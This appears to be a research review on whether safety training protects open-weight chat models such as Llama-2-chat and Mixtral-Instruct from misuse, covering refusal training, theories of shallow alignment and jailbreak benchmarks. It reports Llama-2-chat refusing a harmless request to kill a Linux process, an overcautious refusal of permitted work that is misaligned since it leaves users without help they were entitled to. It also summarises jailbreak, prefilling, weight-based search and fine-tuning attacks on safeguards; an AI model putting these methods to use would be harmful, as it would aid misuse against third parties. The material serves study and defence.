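# Does safety training protect open-weight chat models from misuse? The evidence from Llama-2-chat and Mixtral-Instruct onwards

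## Safety training, open weights and the kinds of misuser

A chat model is a language model trained to answer questions and follow instructions. Most developers also give their models safety training, which is extra fine-tuning, using example answers or human or AI preferences, to make them decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and people can use it only through the developer's service. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights (the billions of numbers set during training), so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Researchers and policymakers dispute how much protection safety training still gives once the weights are public, because the person who wants the harmful answer may also control the model.

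Meta's Llama-2-chat and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, from the French company Mistral AI, are a good starting point because their developers made nearly opposite choices about safety and documented them in detail that few competitors matched. Both models were released in 2023, and neither is near the frontier any longer. *Mixtral 8x7B*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's model database, ranks Mixtral fifth of 33 tracked models at its release and 204th of 248 by June 2026.

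### From predicting text to following preferences

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model's weights to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Llama 2 was pretrained on two trillion tokens from public sources. Meta left out some sites full of personal information but did not otherwise filter the text, and a classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents as probably toxic. Meta chose not to filter further because a model trained on hate speech is better at detecting it, and also seemed to need fewer examples in later safety tuning. As a result, whatever the model had learned about dangerous subjects was still there when safety training began.

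A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains it to answer them. Annotators write prompts and good answers, and the model trains on both, with errors counted only on the answers. Meta stopped at 27,540 examples because it found that the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators'.

Preference training asks people to compare answers, which is easier than writing them. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers and chose one, and the company gathered about 1.4 million of these comparisons. A second network, the reward model, learned from them to score any answer, by making this quantity small:

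$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $r$ the score, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead of the rejected one's. The chat model then trains to produce answers that score well:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{D},\, g \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\tilde{R}_c(g \mid p) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(g \mid p)\,\|\,\pi_0(g \mid p)\big)\Big]$$

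Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximize a reward minus a penalty, averaged over prompts $p$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $g$ that the model generates. The reward, $\tilde{R}_c$, is the reward model's score after rescaling. $\pi_\theta$ is the set of probabilities that the model in training gives to possible answers, and $\pi_0$ is the set it gave at the start of this stage. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets are and is zero when they agree. $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized; Meta used 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for its larger ones.

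The penalty keeps training stable and stops the model from finding odd answers that score well with the reward model but that people wouldn't like. By design, it also keeps the finished chat model fairly close to the one it started from. The formula has no term for safety, so a model trained this way refuses harmful requests only if the reward favours refusing them, which depends on what the comparisons contained.

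### How Meta taught Llama-2-chat to refuse

Meta began safety training with examples written by annotators. For each one, an annotator took a risk category (criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity, or unqualified advice on subjects like medicine) and an attack vector, meaning a style of asking such as role play or a false premise, and wrote a prompt that might draw out an unsafe answer. The annotator then wrote the answer the model should give, which was not always a flat refusal. It was meant to deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks and add further information where possible. After a few thousand examples, the model was writing more detailed safe answers than the average annotator, and the team switched to preference training.

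For that stage Meta built a separate reward model for safety. A full answer to a dangerous question is helpful and unsafe at once, and Touvron and colleagues expected a single scorer to do badly at both jobs. Annotators wrote hostile prompts and picked the safest answer on offer. In 35% of the resulting pairs both answers were unsafe, which gives some idea of how much the early models let through. Training then combined the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$ by a simple rule:

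$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt carries a safety tag, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Safety therefore took priority on prompts that Meta had marked as risky in advance. On all other prompts, it counted only when an answer's safety score was below 0.15. In Meta's own test, 89% of the answers caught by this threshold were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe answers.

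Meta next used context distillation. The model answered hostile prompts with a safety instruction placed in front of them, and Meta then trained it on those safer answers without the instruction, so that it would behave as though the instruction were always present. Using the technique on all prompts made answers vague and led the model to refuse harmless questions. Meta therefore used it only on hostile prompts, and kept the new answer only where the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

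Throughout development, more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, tried to provoke bad answers from the models (red teaming), and Meta used the results in further training. It tracked progress by the number of successful prompts one person could find in an hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Meta held back its 34-billion-parameter model because it lacked time to red-team it. The hourly figure measures resistance to prompts but not to retraining, even though Meta was about to release the weights publicly and encouraged developers to tune them further.

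Meta found that its safety training worked, with low rates of violation in human ratings. When the team increased the amount of safety data in steps from zero to about 100,000 samples, safety scores rose and helpfulness scores held steady. False refusals, where the model declines a legitimate request over an irrelevant safety concern, stayed near 0.05% on ordinary prompts. They were much more common on a set of 210 prompts that sounded dangerous but were harmless.

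Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that Meta ran all the evaluations in its Llama 2 report with a safety prompt in front of the conversation. Meta shipped the model with that prompt as the default, but later dropped the default to regain some helpfulness. Anyone who runs Llama-2-chat without the prompt therefore has a somewhat less guarded model than the one Meta evaluated.

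### What Mistral AI did with Mixtral-Instruct

Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) describe the chat version's training very briefly in *Mixtral of Experts*. They used supervised fine-tuning on an instruction dataset, then direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers. Direct preference optimisation makes the same trade-off between reward and drift as the objective above, but it trains the chat model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

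That method could teach a model to refuse if the training pairs marked refusals as the preferred responses. But Jiang and colleagues report no safety examples, no red teaming and no tests with harmful requests. They report results from two bias benchmarks, which they ran on the base model before any chat tuning. These benchmarks measure stereotypes and sentiment, not willingness to help with a crime.

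Mistral AI's *Model weights*, a documentation page covering Mixtral and many later releases, says the models "are not tuned for safety" because the company wants users to work out moderation for their own purposes. The company's release note, *Mixtral of experts* (2023), says the chat version was tuned for "careful instruction following". It adds that an operator can prompt the model to ban some outputs, and that without such a prompt "the model will just follow whatever instructions are given". Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x7B* calls the chat version a quick demonstration with no moderation mechanisms.

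This safety prompt is a few sentences asking for careful, truthful and harmless answers, and it dates from Mistral AI's earlier, smaller model. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), in *Mistral 7B*, tried it on 175 unsafe prompts, and the model declined every one. It lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, from 6.84 to 6.58, while Llama 2's safety prompt lowered it to 6.38. They also asked Mistral 7B and Llama-2-chat how to kill a Linux process, a routine computing task. With the safety prompts on, Mistral 7B explained the command, but Llama-2-chat refused on ethical grounds.

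The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, so declining 175 out of 175 is a refusal rate of 100%. Attack studies more often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the model to do what it was trained to refuse. The two rates need not add up to 100%, since a model can fail to refuse and still produce something useless. The success rate also depends heavily on who or what judges success. Lyu and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, grade each answer for harm from 1 to 5 and counted only the fives as successes. They gave two unmodified models 400 plain requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation, topics they had picked because tuned models tended to fail on them.

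| Model | Attack success rate without a safety prompt | With Llama 2's safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2.75% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 50% | 4.5% |

The second model is a smaller relative of Mixtral, so its numbers apply only roughly to Mixtral. Half the requests failed even there, which means that a model "not tuned for safety" may still refuse some of the time. But most of its protection came from the prompt, and whoever runs the model controls the prompt. A company building a customer-service assistant will keep it, but someone running the weights at home to write a phishing email has no reason to.

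Researchers can therefore use Llama-2-chat and Mixtral-Instruct to study different questions. Tests on Llama-2-chat can show how much work it takes to remove the protection Meta added. Mixtral-Instruct had hardly any safety training to remove, so tests on it can show what follows from the absence of protection, but a high attack success rate is weak evidence that safety training fails. A study that averages results over both models mixes the two questions.

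### What a closed service can add

Mistral AI released Mixtral's weights for free and also sold access to the model through its own interface. It has since built controls for its hosted service that downloaded copies of the model lack.

The first is filtering. The hosted service used to offer the safety prompt as a simple switch, but Mistral AI's *Safe Prompt* now steers customers towards configurable filters instead. The company's *Moderation & Guardrailing* says these filters check a request before it reaches the model and can block it. *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), which announced the company's filtering model, described system-level guardrails as critical and said that the company's own chat product used the same service. Whether or not such filters work well, they do not depend on the chat model refusing requests.

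The developer of a hosted model can also monitor its traffic, look for patterns across many requests and act against the account behind them. Under Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), a violation can lead to suspension, permanent termination or a report to the authorities, but the policy expressly excludes the company's open models. When someone finds a new weakness in a closed model, the developer can retrain the model or tighten a filter, and every user then gets the corrected version.

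Developers have relied more on these extra layers as models have improved. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Once the weights are on someone else's machine, each of these controls is up to that person. The developer has no account to close and no traffic to watch, and releasing a corrected version doesn't change copies of the old one. Mixtral is an extreme case. Willison (2023), in *Mixtral of experts*, noted at the time that its weights were released through a bare torrent link, posted three days before the company explained what it was. A torrent passes files directly between the people who download them, so there is no central server to switch off. Only legal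 restrictions remain. Meta attached a licence and an acceptable use policy to Llama 2, while Mixtral's Apache 2.0 licence sets no limits on use.

The line between open and closed models is less sharp than this suggests. A business that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can put filters around it, and many people who use such models never handle the weights directly. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them through the service, which allows limited tampering (a change to a model's weights or internal activations that weakens its safeguards). Touvron and colleagues also argue that openness can improve safety because outside researchers will expose risks and build solutions that one company would miss, although those solutions reach only the people who choose to install them.

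### Four kinds of user

Whether safety training works depends on who it has to stop. The evidence is easier to judge separately for four kinds of user, ordered here by how much effort they make.

| User | What the person does | What stands in the way on a closed service | What stands in the way with downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Meets harmful content by accident | Safety training and filters | Safety training, plus whatever the operator adds |
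| Casual misuser | Asks directly for something harmful and gives up if refused | Safety training and filters | Safety training |
| Persistent prompter | Rewords, role-plays and retries, with the weights unchanged | Safety training, filters, monitoring and the risk of a ban | Safety training, for as long as it holds |
| Weight-changer | Retrains or edits the model, or downloads a copy that someone else has changed | No access to the weights | The skill and hardware needed, or the effort of finding a changed copy |

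Most safety training is designed with ordinary users in mind, and they are also the people affected by false refusals. Publishing the weights need not harm them, provided that whoever operates the model leaves the safety training intact. An operator can weaken it by accident. Lyu and colleagues saw refusals weaken after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

The most relevant evidence about casual misusers is how models respond to plain requests, like the 400 in the table of attack success rates. Meta's count of successful prompts per hour is more relevant to persistent prompters, who also have the most to gain from privacy. Fifty failed attempts leave a record on a hosted service but not on a private machine, where the prompter can also drop the safety prompt or use the weights to run an automated search for wording that works.

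The weight-changer category is awkward because it includes people who do very different amounts of work. Retraining a model takes data, hardware and some skill. Using a model that someone else has retrained takes only a search, a download and enough memory to run it. The full Mixtral needs a lot of memory: Mistral AI gives a minimum of 100 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 16 for Mistral 7B. But Mixtral-Instruct's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed 50 compressed versions, which need less memory, and 76 fine-tuned ones. Most of these presumably have nothing to do with removing safeguards, but they show how easily altered copies circulate. Once one person has shared a retrained model, many others can use it. A casual misuser who learns that such a copy exists can become a weight-changer without any new skill, so a high refusal rate on the original weights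 may overstate how well safety training restrains that person.

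## Theories of why trained refusals are easy to lose

Llama-2-chat refused nearly every direct harmful request, but prompting, retraining and editing can all weaken refusals like these. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, which overlap, and several may hold for the same model. The explanations apply to both open and closed models because developers teach both to refuse in much the same way, although retraining and editing are mainly a concern for open-weight models.

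### Competing objectives and gaps in coverage

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, without changing the model's weights. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two flaws in how developers train chat models.

One proposed explanation is that the model has competing objectives. A prompt can make the aims of pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training conflict, for instance by adding harmless-looking rules about wording that leave little room for a refusal. Instruction tuning favours following the rules, and once the answer has begun in a cooperative tone, pretraining makes a sudden refusal unlikely.

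The other flaw is mismatched generalisation. Safety training uses far less text than pretraining, and the text is far less varied. A model can therefore learn abilities, such as reading an unusual encoding, that no safety example covers. It may then answer an encoded request that it would refuse in plain English.

Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They first tested 32 harmful prompts taken or adapted from the two companies' own red teaming, which safety training should have covered. Without an attack, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% of them and Claude to none. The best single attack raised this to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. For both models, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each of the 32 prompts. On 317 new prompts, at least one of the three best attacks worked 96% of the time on GPT-4 and 99%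 on Claude.

The control experiments are better evidence for the theory than these totals. One attack told the model to open its answer cooperatively, and it worked on 22% of prompts with GPT-4, but only 6% when Wei and colleagues replaced that opening with a neutral greeting. Another attack discouraged the usual phrases of refusal and worked on 25%, but on none when they reversed its rules. So the content of the instructions mattered, as competing objectives would predict. The encoding attack fits mismatched generalisation, because the more capable model was more vulnerable to it. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand the encoded requests, while GPT-4 understood them and answered 34%.

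Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve the problem, because each new ability needs its own safety coverage. They also argue that the trade-off between safety and earlier training exists at any model size, because the training objective of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which GPT-4 is based, penalises drift from the starting model.

Their evidence has limits, some of which they acknowledge. They had no access to the weights of these closed models, so they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. They also checked whether answers were on topic, not whether they were accurate. The two flaws are defined so broadly that they can explain almost any jailbreak after the fact, and the strongest attacks exploited both at once, so we can't tell from the success rates how much each contributed. Developers can also close particular gaps. Claude refused every role-play attack,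 apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, although other attacks still worked.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the theory a prominent hypothesis but says the specific reasons for failure remain "insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining several techniques provide new support for mismatched generalisation.

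### Refusals concentrated in the opening words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins, which it calls shallow safety alignment. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time.

To test how much such phrases matter, they had the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, continue from the first words of a refusal. The most effective opening reduced the share of instructions that got harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. Pretraining on ordinary text already teaches a model how refusals tend to continue, so safety training can look successful after teaching little more than the first phrase.

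They then tested whether Meta's training had taken this shortcut. They paired each instruction $x$ with a harmful answer $y$ and moved through the answer one token at a time. At each position $k$ they compared the next-token probabilities of the chat model and the pretrained model:

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. A large divergence means that chat training changed what the model would write next. For both Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Gemma model from Google, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Further into a harmful answer, the chat model behaved much like the base model, which had not been trained to refuse.

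A little arithmetic shows why ordinary testing can miss this. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, training cuts the probability of a harmful opening to zero but doesn't change what follows one. The harmful answer never appears in a test, yet the model is certain to give it if anything gets it past the first token. Standard training does little to correct this. Human annotators don't naturally write answers that start harmful and then turn into refusals. In preference training, the model learns from its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

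As a remedy, Qi and colleagues supplied the missing examples by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal that often came after a fragment of a harmful answer. They added ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. The table gives attack success rates on the 330 instructions.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
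| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for text to add to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling many answers under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Adding recovery examples made the chat model's answers only slightly worse. A judge comparing them with an older OpenAI model's answers preferred the chat model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But the team had no access to Meta's training data and could only add the examples to a finished model, so it couldn't test what they would do as part of the original training.

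In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why training mainly affects the first few tokens of a refusal. Once those tokens are in place, the pretrained model can already predict the rest fairly well, so the later tokens produce little error and change the weights little. Their formal proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In their measurements the probabilities settled at around 0.5, so they describe the real pattern as a softer version of the assumption. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that the training signal concentrates on early tokens, whichever common training method the developer uses.

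Their experiments also suggest that depth is only part of the problem. When they inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued the harmful content more than 75% of the time. Recovery training of the kind Qi and colleagues proposed cut that rate to 18–34%, depending on the length of the passage. Training against interruptions anywhere in the answer cut it to 3–6%.

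Other training methods can make refusals deeper too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged preference training with the standard kind. Its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens, averaged over three models, was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow alignment as typical of current models, but it describes one model that assesses a request before answering, in which the effect of training extends across the whole assessment.

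Shallow alignment describes a model's output, and the model's internal state seems to contain information about harm that its next words don't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of harmfulness grew clearer as a harmful answer went on. These signs were easy to read when the researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn, but much weaker in the answer's own tokens.

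### Suppressed abilities that stay in the weights

Both theories so far assume that the model can still produce the harmful answer. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tested this idea on small models with known abilities. In one task, a model could already count one letter in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count another. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts differed by a fixed amount, so the model could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding that amount.

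Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely removed a model's old ability and usually added a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. Pruning a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, could bring the old behaviour back. Experiments with a language model trained on simple stories gave similar results. By analogy, a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while training a model for an unrelated task. But experimental tasks such as counting letters are very different from refusing to help with a crime, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a capability is idealised.

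*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) compares the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 chat model with their pretrained versions, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions. Safety fine-tuning separated the two kinds of instruction into distinct clusters inside the model. This is compatible with the idea that safety training adds a wrapper, since a model can learn to sort requests without losing the ability to answer them.

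Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, add a reason why a model might drift back towards its earlier behaviour. They treat training as data compression, because a model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. Their model fits a large pretraining dataset $\mathcal{D}_1$, a much smaller alignment dataset $\mathcal{D}_2$ and a still smaller new dataset $\mathcal{D}_3$. As the new dataset grows, the fit to the other two worsens at different rates:

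$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_3|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}$$

$\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, and $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same force. They call the tendency to return to pretraining behaviour "elasticity". In their experiments, performance fell quickly during further fine-tuning, then levelled off near the pretrained model's behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining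 data.

The formula is better evidence for the direction of the drift than for its speed, because it assumes that the model fits all three datasets together. Developers actually train in stages, and the order can matter.

Interpretability researchers have also found that refusal depends heavily on a small part of a model's internal activity. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that refusal can involve regions of that activity with up to five independent dimensions, rather than a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including declining harmful requests and asking for missing information, and found clearly different internal patterns. Yet strengthening any one of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests,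 both harmful and harmless. The extra complexity also did little to protect safety refusals in particular, because suppressing their pattern nearly eliminated them, while the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete or unsupported requests.

Jailbreaks also seem to work through several internal mechanisms. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained detectors to predict success from the internal activity of five open-weight models. On the kinds of attack they were trained on, the detectors were at least 70% accurate for all five models and more than 80% accurate for three. On unfamiliar kinds, they often did worse than chance, though they did better on a Mistral model that Kirch and colleagues describe as having no safety fine-tuning. A defence built around one internal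 signal could therefore miss an attack that works differently.

### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can draw out any behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible. They write the model's probabilities for text as a mixture:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_{-} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_{+}$$

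$\mathbb{P}_{-}$ is a component that behaves badly, $\mathbb{P}_{+}$ is one that behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the bad component's weight before the user has written anything. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small, but a prompt can raise it again. Text that the bad component is more likely to produce shifts the mixture in its favour, much as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. If each sentence multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$, then after $n$ sentences they are:

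$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta n}$$

Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of 0.001 and each sentence doubles its odds, so that $\beta = \ln 2$.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of bad to good | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 999 | 97.0% |

After ten sentences, the two components have about equal weight. If better safety training cut the harmful component's starting weight a thousandfold, to one in a million, the attacker would need only ten more sentences. A starting weight of exactly zero would stay at zero however long the prompt was.

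The theorem guarantees that a misaligning prompt exists with this number of sentences:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and $\epsilon$ is how close the model's average score must come to the bad component's level. In the toy case, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a required length of a little over 15 sentences. A fixed safety prompt increases the required length in proportion to its size. Generating several answers and choosing the best-behaved one helps only a little, because the required length grows with the logarithm of the number of answers.

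Besides a small chance of a bad sentence, the proof requires the bad component to behave badly whatever the prompt and to remain distinguishable from the good one, so that each further sentence keeps shifting the odds. It also assumes that every sentence has a true behaviour score, that the weights stay fixed, and that the model can take in a prompt of the required length.

Whether real models meet these conditions is uncertain. A language model can normally produce any text, because it gives every possible token some probability, but this doesn't establish that it contains a lasting, separable pattern of bad behaviour. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract such a pattern, so they fine-tuned models to behave badly and used those as stand-ins. Across their Llama experiments, they estimated that the pattern's starting weight was between about one in 65 million and one in 10 trillion. But each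 sentence multiplied its odds by at least about 150, and Llama-2-13B-chat shifted towards the bad behaviour after roughly three sentences.

These experiments covered attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. The main theorem also concerns only the next sentence, so a model could meet its conditions and still fail to write long, correct instructions for something dangerous. However, the estimated value of $\beta$ was about five times higher in the chat model than in the pretrained one, and Wolf and colleagues conjecture that preference training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier for a prompt to single out.

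### What the accounts predict

Wei and colleagues wrote about prompts, so the predictions about retraining in the first row of the table are an extension of their argument. Wolf and colleagues' theorem assumes fixed weights, so it doesn't cover retraining.

| Account | Prompt attacks | Harmful retraining | Harmless retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation | Work when they set helpfulness against safety or use forms that safety training missed | Rewards compliance directly, so refusals weaken | May strengthen instruction-following at the expense of safety |
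| Shallow alignment | Work when they change how the answer begins | Works quickly by changing the first few tokens | Weakens refusals when the new data changes the usual openings |
| Suppressed capability | Can reach abilities that training left in place | Restores those abilities with little data | Can disturb the wrapper or pull the model back towards pretraining |
| Long-prompt theorem | Work if the prompt is long enough and the assumptions hold | No prediction | No prediction |

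The first three accounts all predict that harmful retraining will succeed quickly, so that result does little to separate them. Harmless retraining is a better test. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a summarisation dataset for more than 600 steps, most of the loss of safety came in the first ten. They suggest that the chat model had become very confident in its polite stock openings, and that data without those openings forced large early changes, which also weakened its refusals. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) makes a related prediction based on elasticity, that the examples furthest from what a model would have written do most to pull it back towards its pretrained behaviour.

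The accounts seem to disagree about whether deeper safety training would last longer, but they use "deeper" in different senses. Ji and colleagues found that more thoroughly aligned models reverted faster. For them, depth is how far alignment has moved the model from its pretrained state. Qi and colleagues, who define depth as how far into an answer the training has an effect, found that recovery training made refusals more durable, especially under harmless retraining. A developer could increase one kind of depth without increasing the other by the same amount.

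Under the suppressed-capability account, the knowledge needed for harmful answers is still in the weights after safety training. Retraining on a few examples should therefore make the model answer harmful requests competently, not just stop refusing them, even if the examples contain little of that knowledge. If the developer kept the knowledge out of pretraining, the same examples should only stop the refusals.

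## Benchmark tests with harmful prompts

Most people who misuse a model will use it as released rather than retrain it. The best evidence of how it will respond to them comes from benchmarks, in which researchers give many models the same harmful requests and score the answers in the same way. Benchmarks also allow the most direct comparison between open-weight and closed models.

### Meta's ratings of Llama-2-chat

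Before releasing Llama-2-chat, Touvron and colleagues tested it and several rivals on about 2,000 hostile prompts (1,351 single questions and 623 longer conversations). Three people rated each answer from 1 (a severe safety violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful), and an answer counted as a violation if the majority rated it 1 or 2. Every size of Llama-2-chat had a violation rate similar to or lower than those of its rivals, which included OpenAI's closed ChatGPT and the open-weight models Falcon, MPT and Vicuna. All the models produced more violations in the longer conversations.

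The raters agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied Meta's guidelines consistently. Touvron and colleagues warn that the standards in these guidelines probably favour Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained to its own idea of a safe answer. A model can also get a low violation rate by saying very little. Falcon usually wrote only a sentence or two, so it had few chances to break a rule, and many of its answers scored 3, meaning safe but not helpful.

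### HarmBench

In early 2024, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues independently tested 33 models, 24 open and nine closed, with 18 attack methods in *HarmBench*. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as evidence of what causes weak refusals.

HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, such as writing malware or harassing someone. Of these, 200 are standard requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of background information and 110 come with an image. Mazeika and colleagues tried to leave out requests that many people might make for good reasons. For each behaviour $y$, an attack method $g$ produces $N$ test prompts, and the attack success rate on a model $f$ is:

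$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a test prompt and $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer, cut off after $T$ tokens. The classifier $c$, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A clear attempt counts even when it is wrong, so a model that writes a broken keylogger (a program that secretly records typing) still fails the test. The rate measures how often a model attempts the harmful task, and is only weak evidence of how useful its help would be.

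The table gives attack success rates on the 200 standard behaviours. In the third kind of attack, a second language model keeps rewording the request until the target complies. The fourth uses the target's weights to search for text that makes a harmful answer more likely.

| Model | Access | Plain request | Human-written jailbreaks | Rewording by a second model | Search using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
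| Llama-2-7B-chat | Open | 0.0% | 0.1% | 7.5% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | Open | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 36.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Open | 46.0% | 71.1% | 61.0% | 88.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Open | 40.0% | 60.9% | 68.8% | Not run |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | Closed | 16.5% | 25.9% | 51.5% | Not possible |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Closed | 10.0% | 3.9% | 38.5% | Not possible |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Closed | 7.0% | 1.5% | 39.0% | Not possible |
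| Claude 1 | Closed | 1.5% | 1.4% | 13.0% | Not possible |
| Claude 2.1 | Closed | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.5% | Not possible |

Llama-2-chat refused direct harmful requests as reliably as Claude 2.1 and more reliably than either version of GPT-4, while Mistral AI's models complied with nearly half of them. Open weights alone can't explain weak refusals, and the difference between the two open families matches their developers' choices about safety training.

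Openness does make a model more vulnerable to the search in the last column, because an attacker needs the weights to run it directly on that model. The search worked on about a third of the standard behaviours even with Llama-2-chat, though it took about 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU to produce one prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model. Keeping the weights private prevents this direct search but not every automated attack. When Mazeika and colleagues developed prompts on one model and reused them on others, the prompts succeeded 81.9% of the time on both Mixtral and GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 7.0% on Llama-2-70B-chat and 0% on Claude 2.1.

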